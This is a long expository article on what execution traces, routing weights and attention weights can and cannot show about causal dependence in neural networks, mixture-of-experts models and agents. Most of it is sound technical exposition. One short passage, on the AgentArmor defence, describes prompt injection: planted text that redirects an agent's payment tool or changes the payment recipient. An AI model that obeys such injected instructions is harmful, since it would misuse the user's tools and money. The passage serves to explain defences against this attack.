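# Execution traces and causal dependence in neural systems: what recorded activations and routing can and cannot show

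## What an execution trace records and what a causal dependency is

An execution trace records which parts of a computer system executed in a single run, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. Engineers have kept traces of ordinary software for decades. They now also keep them for systems built from neural networks, and often look at the trace first after a failure. Part B of a system depends causally on part A if a change to A would change B. A trace does not record what would happen after such a change, because it covers only the run that took place.

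The difference matters when someone assigns blame. An engineer who reads a log and concludes that the search tool ruined an answer is claiming that the answer would have been right if the tool had returned something better. That may well be true, and the log may make it plausible, but the log doesn't record what would have happened with a better search result.

The component blamed for an outcome can be an attention head inside a network, a whole model in a pipeline, or a single step in an agent's run. What a trace records depends a good deal on whether a network, a pipeline, or an agent produced it.

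### What three kinds of system leave on record

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion in which $a^{(0)} = x$ is the input, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ is the output of layer $l$, and the last layer's output is the model's output. The vectors $a^{(l)}$ are the activations. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In a typical language model, each head mixes information from the current position and all earlier ones, using weights that add up to one.

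A transformer's trace can therefore hold activations and attention weights. The attention weights are part of the routing record, which shows where the system sent information or control. An engineer could in principle store every number the network computed, but even that complete trace would describe only one run on one input.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model changes one part of this design. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through attention and then through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer has many such networks side by side, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them. Most designs pick afresh for each token, though *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also mentions routing by sequence or by document. The router is usually a single matrix that turns the token's vector $x$ into one score per expert. A softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales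 them to add up to one, then gives the weights $g_i(x)$. As Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write it, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest weights and $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes from the token.

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. A softmax over all four gives the two selected experts weights of about 0.64 and 0.24. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that applies the softmax only to the selected experts, which gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 for the same scores. Both conventions are valid, but a stored weight is hard to interpret without knowing which one the model uses.

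Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Yoon and colleagues study, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 experts per layer for each token. One token therefore triggers 384 of the 6,144 possible expert computations. The other 5,760 never run, so the trace has no outputs for them, rather than outputs of zero.

Routing records can contain less than the formula suggests. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes a feature for recording routing in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The feature returns one expert ID for each token, layer and selection slot, so 50 generated tokens in a model with 40 MoE layers and 22 experts per token produce 44,000 integers. In the documentation's code, the router returns the selected experts' IDs and weights, but the software copies only the IDs. This suits the feature's purpose of letting a later training step reuse the same experts, but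 for attribution it leaves out how heavily each selected expert counted and how close the others came to being selected.

In a compound system, whole models call one another, or call search engines and ordinary programs. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) studies a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector processes the camera image, and when it finds a speed sign, it calls a classifier that reads the limit. Four more classifiers handle other kinds of object. A hook on each module stores its inputs and outputs, its confidence scores and the modules it called next. These records form a tree, with a node for each module that ran and an edge wherever one module passed data to another.

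Agents are compound systems in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools along the way. *CausalFlow* (2026) writes an agent's trace as a sequence $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$, in which each step contains an action, such as reasoning or a tool call, and sometimes a resulting observation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies of such records. Depending on the logging tool, a log may include prompts and responses, messages between agents, timestamps, costs and the agent's written plans. Many logging tools group these into spans, each covering one operation and nested inside a parent span. Wang and colleagues note that the instrumentation framework determines the parent-child relations, so the nesting partly reflects where a programmer put the logging wrappers and can't simply be read as cause and effect.

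Chowdhury and D'Souza's method scores each module by how often it misbehaves in tests where the system fails. They introduce it as a way to find the earliest failure in the causal chain. But they list among its limitations that execution traces "capture observed rather than true causal dependencies", and in the conclusion they call its attributions "correlational, not causal". This leaves open what a true causal dependency is and how to find one.

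### Interventions and Pearl's three levels

Causal dependence is usually defined formally in terms of a causal model. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) summarises a framework in which a causal model is a set of variables and equations that describe how they depend on one another. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In a neural network, the equations are known because they are the layers, and an intervention sets a component's value or a routing decision from outside, then runs the rest of the system forward. The component's causal effect is the difference in outcome between the run with the intervention and the same run without it. The analyst has to specify the outcome, such as the probability of a particular next token or whether a program passes its tests, because a component can have a large effect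 on one outcome and none on another.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, associates these levels with seeing, doing and imagining, and uses aspirin as an example.

- **Association**, $P(y \mid x)$: what goes together? People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than other people to have a headache, because the headache is why they took it.
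- **Intervention**, $P(y \mid do(x))$: what happens if we change something? If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? A trial that assigns aspirin at random can answer this.
- **Counterfactual**: what would have happened in this case? I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone anyway?

It is easy to miss that a counterfactual claim requires more than the results of an intervention. Suppose a large trial finds that 80 of every 100 people recover with aspirin and 60 of every 100 recover without it. Of the 80 who recovered with aspirin, at least 20 recovered because of it, and as many as 40 may have, since 40 in 100 would have stayed ill without it. Aspirin therefore made the difference for between a quarter and a half of the people who took it and recovered, but the trial can't narrow that range or identify those people.

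Joshi and colleagues apply the same levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that association shows that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If an experimenter overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes, that intervention supports a claim about what editing this layer does under the conditions tested. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

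Evidence from one level does not generally settle questions on the level above, and a theorem shows that this is normal for causal models. Fault attribution usually belongs on the counterfactual level. The note on the hierarchy compares counterfactuals to the test in a civil court, where a defendant counts as the cause of an injury if the injury would probably not have happened but for the defendant's actions. The claim that a retriever caused a particular wrong answer has the same form.

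It is not clear how far claims about a neural network can reach the counterfactual level. Pearl's difficulty with human subjects is that nobody can give a patient a drug and then rerun the same week without it. With a network, one can more or less do that by feeding in the same prompt and altering one activation. Joshi and colleagues accept a conclusion of this sort for a single forward pass, but they also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. These positions are probably compatible, because whether a counterfactual can be tested depends on the variable being changed. Setting one particular number in layer 12 to zero is well defined, but setting "the model's belief that the request is harmless" to false is not, because many different edits could count as doing so and they need not have the same effect.

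### Data dependence and control dependence

One component can influence another in two ways, which compiler designers have long distinguished. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) illustrates both with short code examples. If a program computes `A = B*C` and then `D = A*E+1`, the second line has a data dependence on the first because it uses the value of `A`. If the program reads `if (A) then B = C*D`, the assignment to `B` has a control dependence on `A`, because `A` determines whether the multiplication happens but is not one of the numbers multiplied. In the paper's general definition, an operation has a control dependence on a branching point if one exit from the branch always leads to the operation and another may bypass it.

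In the railway system, the speed-sign classifier gets its input from the detector, which is data dependence, and runs only if the detector reports a speed sign, which is control dependence. In an MoE layer, the same vector $x$ is the input to the selected experts and to the router that selects them, so the experts' computation depends on $x$ in both ways. A dense transformer has almost no control dependence within a forward pass, since every component processes every input.

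*AgentArmor* (2025) treats an agent's choice of tool as control and the tool's parameters as data. The system defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read. For example, an injected sentence works through data if it changes the recipient of a payment, and through control if it gets the agent to open the payment tool.

An agent's log is rarely enough to establish either kind of dependence, because both pass through a language model with a long text in its context. AgentArmor uses another language model to infer which earlier items a tool call depended on. CausalFlow uses fixed rules: a tool's response depends on the call that produced it, and a reasoning step depends on the previous reasoning step and on any observations it refers to. Both methods produce a graph that looks much like a causal network, with arrows that are reasonable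 hypotheses about dependence. CausalFlow uses them as a starting point, then replaces steps and reruns what follows.

### What the order of events shows

The order of events in time seems more reliable than inferred causal arrows. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) considers separate processes that communicate only by messages and have no perfectly accurate common clock. It defines a relation "happened before", written $a \to b$, which holds if $a$ comes earlier than $b$ in the same process, if $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from $a$ to $b$. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

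Lamport wrote that $a \to b$ can also be read as "it is possible for event a to causally affect event b". The relation is therefore better at ruling out influence than at establishing it. If two agents search the web in parallel and exchange no messages, directly or through others, a bad result from one cannot explain a mistake by the other. This conclusion requires a log that covers every channel between them, and it could fail if both edited a shared file that nobody monitored.

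When a single agent works in sequence, we can infer little from the order of its steps about which ones influenced others. In a run of 50 steps, each step could have influenced any later one, which gives 1,225 possible influences. The log would show the same order whether step 3 caused step 40 to fail or had no effect on it.

### Running the system again

Researchers in medicine and economics mostly have to infer causes from existing records. Someone who has a neural network's weights and code can run the network again with one thing changed. Yoon and colleagues do this with routing. At one token and one layer, they replace the selected experts with a different set of the same size, recompute the weights on those experts, and run the rest of the model forward with everything else fixed. They then measure the probability of the next token in a solution they had verified as correct. They try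 32 alternative sets for each token.

In the main experiment, on the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model gave the hardest 7% or so of tokens an average probability of 40.2% with the experts the router chose and 60.6% with the best set of experts the researchers tried. Some gap was bound to appear, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the results, from a pool that included the router's choice. But they could not have got the 60.6% figure from the routing record, because the model had not run the alternative computations before they tested them.

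A stored log alone is not enough to carry out an intervention, which requires the weights, the code and the input. For an agent, it also requires the tools and the outside world to be in the state they were in at the step being changed, because everything after that step has to run again. A company that uses a model through a paid API may have a perfect log of every call but no access to the weights. It can intervene on a step of the run by editing a message and calling the model again, provided the API still serves the same model, but it cannot switch off an attention head or send a token to a different expert.

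## Why one trace fits several causal structures

Someone who has only a log and cannot rerun the system may be unable to tell very different systems apart. An example with four variables shows this. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. The system copies $X$ to two components, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, then computes an output $Y$ by one of five rules. The table gives the values from a run with $X = 1$, followed by what $Y$ would have been in that run if someone had set $A$, $B$ or both to 0.

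| Rule for $Y$ | Recorded $A$, $B$, $Y$ | $Y$ with $A$ set to 0 | $Y$ with $B$ set to 0 | $Y$ with both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ AND $B$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $X$ directly | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five systems leave the same trace. They also all record zeros when $X = 0$, so a log of a million runs would contain only these two traces.

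Suppose that 1 is the wrong answer and someone blames $A$. Changing $A$ would have corrected the answer under the first and third rules, but not under the other three. Under the second rule, $A$ matches $Y$ in every run only because both get their value from a common cause, $X$, so the match doesn't show that $A$ affects $Y$.

With $A$ OR $B$, either component is enough to keep $Y$ at 1, so switching off one at a time shows no effect from either. The result is the same when $Y$ comes directly from $X$. Only setting both components to 0 in the same run distinguishes the two cases. Trained networks also contain this kind of redundancy, and searching for it takes many tests because 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three.

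A different input can sometimes replace the joint intervention. When $X = 0$, setting $A$ to 1 gives $Y = 1$ under the OR rule and $Y = 0$ under the direct rule. But single changes on that input can't distinguish the AND rule from the direct rule, so neither input is enough by itself.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. If the log is the only evidence, all five rules are in one class. In the run with $X = 1$, changing $A$ and $B$ separately distinguishes all the rules except the last two, which can be told apart by changing both at once.

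They want researchers to state which quantity a claim is about, which interventions would measure it, and which alternatives the evidence leaves open. By that standard, several common methods support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, re-describes a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. A good reconstruction shows that the features describe the activations well, but another set might do so equally well. A written description of a feature can predict when it will be active without showing whether the feature affects the output. If ablating a group of components changes the model's behaviour, the group affects behaviour on the prompts tested, but other groups might pass the same test.

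### Why more observations may not help

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much collecting more data can help when a log is ambiguous. They call two models history-equivalent if both produce the observed state. The limit depends on the two models that fit all the data but disagree about the largest share of interventions. In the worst case, any method that learns only from observations will be wrong, on average, about at least half that share.

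In the table, the AND rule and the direct rule disagree in all three intervention columns. By the same reasoning, any method of guessing the rule from the log will get at least half of those entries wrong in the worst case. Logging more runs does not lower this bound, because the combination $A = 0$, $B = 1$ never occurs without an intervention.

The researchers also trained image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour varied with digit size. After 60,000 training examples, the networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits. Labels based only on colour differed from the shape-based labels just as often. The held-out pictures couldn't reveal these differences because the colour-based and shape-based labels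 matched on every one.

Their remedy is to list candidate explanations, run an intervention for which they predict different results, discard those that predicted the wrong result, and repeat. The procedure stops when no intervention within a chosen resource limit can separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was on the list, every remaining candidate then makes the same predictions as it does for all interventions within that limit. The digit classifiers needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture. But even for systems of simple on-off variables with two inputs each, deciding whether a separating intervention exists within the limit is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case.

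The guarantee depends heavily on which candidate rules are listed. Suppose an engineer considers only the first four rules in the table, and the true rule is the fifth. Setting $A$ alone to 0 leaves $Y$ at 1, and so does setting $B$ alone to 0. That eliminates every candidate except $A$ OR $B$, so the engineer wrongly accepts it. Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure in networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate explanation relied. Their procedure could certify a false explanation without any sign of error. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the affected certificates, so such checks are worth running but miss many errors.

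### Effects that leave no correlation

In the five systems, the log contained correlations without effects. The reverse can also happen. Let a component $C$ feed a second component $M$, and let both feed the output:

$$M = 2C + E, \qquad Y = M - 2C$$

Here $E$ is another influence on $M$, independent of $C$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = E$. $C$ raises $Y$ through $M$ and lowers it directly by the same amount, so $C$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated over many runs.

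In a run with $C = 3$ and $E = 1$, $M$ is 7 and $Y$ is 1. If we set $C$ to 0 and let $M$ respond, $M$ falls to 1 and $Y$ stays at 1. If we set $C$ to 0 but hold $M$ at its recorded value of 7, $Y$ rises to 7. The first comparison measures the total effect of changing $C$, which is zero, and the second measures the direct effect, which is an increase of 6 in $Y$. An engineer who concluded from the log that $C$ was idle would be wrong, because changing $C$ would change $Y$ if $M$ were replaced with a part that didn't compensate for it.

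In that example, an ordinary intervention on $C$ also showed no effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the observations mislead but an intervention would reveal the effect. Half of a group of patients receive a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. These figures would fit a treatment that does nothing, but they also fit one that would raise the recovery rate to three quarters if everyone received it. In the second case, hidden factors determine both who gets the treatment and who would benefit from it, and the patients who would benefit all go untreated.

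Hidden factors can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that only naturally resistant patients develop, and those patients tend to survive anyway. Similarly, a software module could have a good record because the system calls it mainly for easy cases.

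### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem in these examples is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). For almost every causal model, knowing the exact probabilities at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered, and more data from the same level cannot answer them. This is because two models can agree on everything at the lower level and still differ at the higher one.

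"Almost every" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being one whose lower level determines everything above it. Such models can still exist, just as a dart must land on some point of a board even though its probability of hitting any particular point is zero.

One of the exceptions is a deterministic model in which $X$ is the result of a coin flip and $Y$ copies $X$. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the results of interventions settle every counterfactual question in this model. Neural networks are often deterministic too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a feedforward network as a causal model with no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. Rerunning the same input with one specified change can therefore settle a counterfactual about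 that run.

For every causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the variables depend on one another, the proof builds the second model by having a single hidden cause determine all of them. The variables remain correlated as before, but changing one no longer affects any other.

Knowing the order of events is not enough to identify the causal structure. In all five systems described at the start, $X$ comes first, then $A$ and $B$, then $Y$. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem for models that share a known order in time. They also show that no statistical test can verify an assumption that would, in general, let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental results.

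Analysts can still learn about causes from observations, but they have to add something, such as a trustworthy causal graph or an assumption about what kinds of graph are plausible. Much successful causal inference works this way. Whether it works for neural networks depends on whether the usual assumptions hold for them.

### Causal discovery in deterministic networks

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover a causal graph from observations. Many look for conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. The widely used PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line between any pair it finds to be independent given other variables.

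The deletions are justified only under an assumption called faithfulness, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) presents as the converse of the causal Markov condition. The Markov condition determines which independences must appear in the data, given the graph, and faithfulness is the assumption that there are no others. The cancelling paths above violate faithfulness, because $C$ and $Y$ are independent even though $C$ feeds directly into $Y$.

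Ibeling and Icard mention a well-known result that, for a given graph, such violations have probability zero if the model's parameters come from a smooth distribution. I don't expect this to reassure anyone studying a trained network, because an optimiser has adjusted its parameters together.

A near-cancellation can also mislead when data are limited. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives an example with a total causal effect of only 0.04, and shows that the algorithm's output can be wrong even when it contains no internal conflict.

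Determinism is a more basic problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain in which $X$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $Z$, with $Y$ an exact function of $X$. $Y$ adds no information about $Z$ once we know $X$, so the algorithm infers that $Y$ and $Z$ have no direct connection and deletes the link between them. $X$ also adds no information about $Z$ once we know $Y$, so the algorithm deletes the link between $X$ and $Z$ too. $Z$ ends up connected to nothing, although changing $X$ or $Y$ would change it.

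The problem is even worse in the five systems, because the values of all the other variables can be worked out from any one of them. An algorithm that tested whether each pair of variables was independent given each remaining variable, before deleting any lines, would then delete every line.

The same thing happens in a neural network. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about finding circuits in networks, concludes that no faithful graph over the activations exists, because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. Recording only some of the neurons can make the data look random again. But the unrecorded neurons may then be common causes of the recorded ones, and the basic PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

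Researchers have adapted causal discovery methods to deterministic relations, usually by adding tests that detect them. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several of these methods and notes that they still recover the structure only up to an equivalence class. *Factored space models* (2024) replaces causal graphs with a different formalism, partly because the usual rule for reading independences off a graph is undefined for variables that are exact functions of others. Its examples include computer programs. The new formalism describes independence in such systems more soundly, but it can't recover the missing columns of the table from the two traces.

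### A test where the true wiring was known

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record the activity of many neurons and try to infer which connect to which. In a real brain, they can rarely check the answer. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete used simulated networks whose wiring they had chosen.

Researchers arranged neurons in a ring and gave each the same pattern of connections to the others, with weights that followed a "Mexican hat" curve around the ring. A single number scaled all the weights, so they could vary the strength of recurrence, or feedback among the neurons, without changing the layout. They then applied a range of inference methods to the recorded activity and compared the results with the true connections. *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that even sophisticated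 methods with unlimited data from every cell tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected.

The errors appeared when the recurrent weights were strong. Such a network forms stable patterns, with several bumps of activity around the ring, and neurons in different bumps can be active together without being directly connected. A good method should explain these correlations through the connections that do exist. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the errors to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the statistical model used to analyse them, and some mismatch is inevitable outside a simulation.

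*Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Kijung Yoon, 2025) repeated this kind of test with 100 simulated neurons and 4.8 million time steps. A standard method, which predicts each neuron's spikes from the earlier spikes of the others, still inferred false connections, with a normalised error of 0.244. A more flexible method based on a graph neural network reduced the error to 0.061, so the failure is partly due to the choice of method.

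The amount of correlation also affected the error. In two versions of the network with an external input, the standard method's error was 0.259 when the activity formed several bumps and 0.125 when different wiring produced only one. Kijung Yoon also hid some neurons from the analysis and added stand-ins for them to the model. Adding more stand-ins kept improving the model's predictions of the spikes, but the error in the inferred wiring levelled off or rose slightly. A model can thus get better at predicting a recording without getting closer to the circuit that produced it. Yoon does not claim that the inferred circuit is the only one that fits.

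As a remedy, Das and Fiete suggested suppressing the network's activity with a brief input, then recording what happens shortly afterwards, before the stable pattern returns. They found that with enough of this data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to undisturbed activity. The improvement came from a crude intervention that didn't require control over individual neurons.

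Engineers who work on artificial networks can usually read the connections from the weights, so the result is more relevant to attempts to infer from activity alone which components influence which, especially when the activity of many components rises and falls together.

### What the weights add to a trace

If an engineer has the full trace and all the weights, nothing about the network is hidden, and every counterfactual about that run has a definite answer. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that someone who knows the mechanisms can obtain any causal information by computing it directly or by simulating the mechanisms. Their theorem applies to people who have only the data that the mechanisms produced.

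But the engineer still has to compute the answer, which in practice means carrying out the intervention. In a very simple system, algebra can replace the run. For example, if $Y = M - 2C$, lowering $C$ by 3 with $M$ held fixed raises $Y$ by 6. This calculation still uses a value that $C$ did not have in the recorded run, and large networks with many nonlinear steps rarely allow such a shortcut to the exact answer.

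The trace contributes little to this. In a deterministic network, the input and the weights are enough to reproduce every recorded activation, so a stored trace mainly saves recomputing the parts upstream of the change. An engineer who has the weights but has not yet run the altered computation is like someone who knows the rule for $Y$ in the first table but has not filled in the last three columns.

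## Why a routing weight does not measure a component's effect

A routing weight is a multiplier. A component's contribution also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies, and its effect depends on what later parts of the network do with the result. Routing weights therefore cannot be read as shares of credit or blame, even though they look more like a measure of importance than anything else in a trace. A word that gets 90% of an attention head's weight does not necessarily account for 90% of the head's effect, nor does an expert with twice the weight of the next necessarily have twice the effect.

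### Weight, contribution and effect

Suppose a layer combines two sources with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first source supplies the vector (1, 0) and the second supplies (0, 20). The layer's output is

$$0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 20) = (0.9,\ 2)$$

The second source has a ninth of the first one's weight, yet its contribution is more than twice as long. The next part of the network determines whether that extra length matters. The table gives the final output under four possible rules for that part, first as recorded and then with one source's contribution set to zero.

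| The next part computes | Recorded output | Without the first source | Without the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The sum of the coordinates | 2.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 if the sum is above 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the sum is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first source matters in the first row, and only the second matters in the third row. In the last row, removing either source alone changes nothing. The weights (0.9 and 0.1) and the two contributions are the same in every row, so neither the weights nor the contributions are enough to work out the effects.

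The result also depends on how one removes a source. Many experiments rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Removing the first source would then give the second a weight of 1, and the sum would rise from 2.9 to 20 instead of falling to 2.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure of contribution for attention. Each token supplies a value vector $v_j$, and the head adds these up with attention weights $\alpha_j$ to produce an output $o$. Token $j$'s share of that output is

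$$c_j = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the value vector's length relative to the output's, and how closely the two vectors align. The shares add up to one, and a token whose value vector points against the output has a negative share. In the example above, the tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have shares of 0.17 and 0.83.

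In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in these shares across all tokens. Excluding the first token of each text raised the figure to 44.9%, and also multiplying the weight by the cosine raised it to 83.4%. So for most tokens, weight is a rough guide to contribution, and direction accounts for much of the remaining variation.

They then tested the measure by intervention. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by contribution, and by two measures in between, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and ran the rest of the network. In all four language models they tried, removing the tokens with the highest contributions did more damage than removing those with the highest attention weights, and removing the tokens with the lowest contributions did less damage than removing those with the lowest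 weights. They excluded some first tokens and similar ones because removing them does a different kind of damage.

An engineer can calculate contributions from a stored trace if it includes the value vectors as well as the weights. This makes contributions more useful than the weights alone for choosing which components to test. But they show only what reached the layer's output, and they would be identical in all four rows of the table.

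### Attention sinks

The first token needs separate treatment because it is often an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions whether or not its content is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between the large attention it receives and its small contribution.

Attention weights add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. If it has nothing useful to add at some position, it can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a sink, a token with a very short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that this works because the length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.05 on tokens whose value vectors have length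 2. Its output can be no longer than 0.195, and the sink accounts for less than half of that limit, even though an attention map would show it with 95% of the weight.

Short value vectors at the sink seem to be common. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports them in five language models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Even so, two sets of experiments suggest that causal attribution should not ignore sinks.

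In the first, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose steadily as the vectors shrank. These vectors tend to point slightly against those of the other tokens, which tend to point the same way as one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the first token cancels a drift that would build up from many small attention weights. If so, its short value vector has an effect because of its direction and because so many positions receive it.

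The second set of experiments, on models that process images, found two kinds of sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call one kind a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. Its value vector is usually less than a fifth of the ordinary length, so attending to it adds almost nothing. The other kind broadcasts. Its value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention map.

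Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero substantially changed the model's final representations. Doing the same to a no-op sink changed them little, but preventing other positions from attending to it was much more disruptive. Deleting a weight and zeroing the vector it multiplies have the same effect on a weighted sum, so the difference must come from the other weights, which grow when positions can no longer attend to the sink. The no-op sink's large weight mattered, even though its contribution was close to zero, because it kept attention away from tokens that would have contributed more.

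### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights explain before most of this work on sinks. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied fairly small recurrent networks that used attention for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions. A word's attention weight usually correlated only weakly with how much the output changed when they deleted the word. By shuffling the weights or searching for alternatives, they also often found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged.

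The deletion test gives the most direct evidence about effects, but it is an imperfect way to compare them with attention weights. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position contains information from neighbouring words, so deleting a word changes many vectors, while the attention weight applies to only one. The search for alternative weights shows that the model could have produced the same output with different weights, but not that the original weights had no effect in the recorded run.

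In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so there might be no trained model that would produce them. They therefore trained whole models to make predictions similar to the original model's but with different attention weights. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It performed better with the original model's weights than with weights from the models trained to attend differently, so the original weights evidently contained useful information about the task. On some datasets, however, a model with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so the learned weights could hardly have been essential there.

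The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Weights can contain information about which words are relevant to a task and still be a poor estimate of what would happen if one word changed. Fault attribution needs that estimate, and only the deletion test addresses it in this dispute.

### Routing between layers

Attention heads route information between positions in a text. A newer design, Block Attention Residuals, also routes it between depths in the network. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so every earlier contribution has a fixed weight of one. Block Attention Residuals replaces this total with a weighted average of earlier states, using weights that the model computes as it runs. These weights look useful for studying information flow because the trace now includes the weight each layer applied to each earlier state.

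Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable*, tested whether routing weights predict causal effects. The main model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and learned its routing weights during training. The task used 200 short prompts that paired names with values, such as colours or shapes, and the model had to identify the value paired with one of the names. It gave the correct value a higher probability than each of three alternatives on 54% of the prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

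Javadov divided the earlier states into four groups: the original token embedding, the current state, the most recently completed block of layers, and older completed blocks. The intervention masked one group and rescaled the remaining weights. If $\alpha_s$ is the recorded weight on source $s$, and $m_s$ is 0 for masked sources and 1 for the others, the new weight is

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\,\alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\,\alpha_{s'}}$$

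The table compares the average recorded weight with the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. Each layer's attention part and feed-forward part (also called an MLP) have separate routing weights.

| Part of the layer | Source | Average weight | Fall in log-probability when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Current state | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Feed-forward | Embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
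| Feed-forward | Latest completed block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Feed-forward | Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Attention | Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Attention | Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| Attention | Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Attention | Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 |

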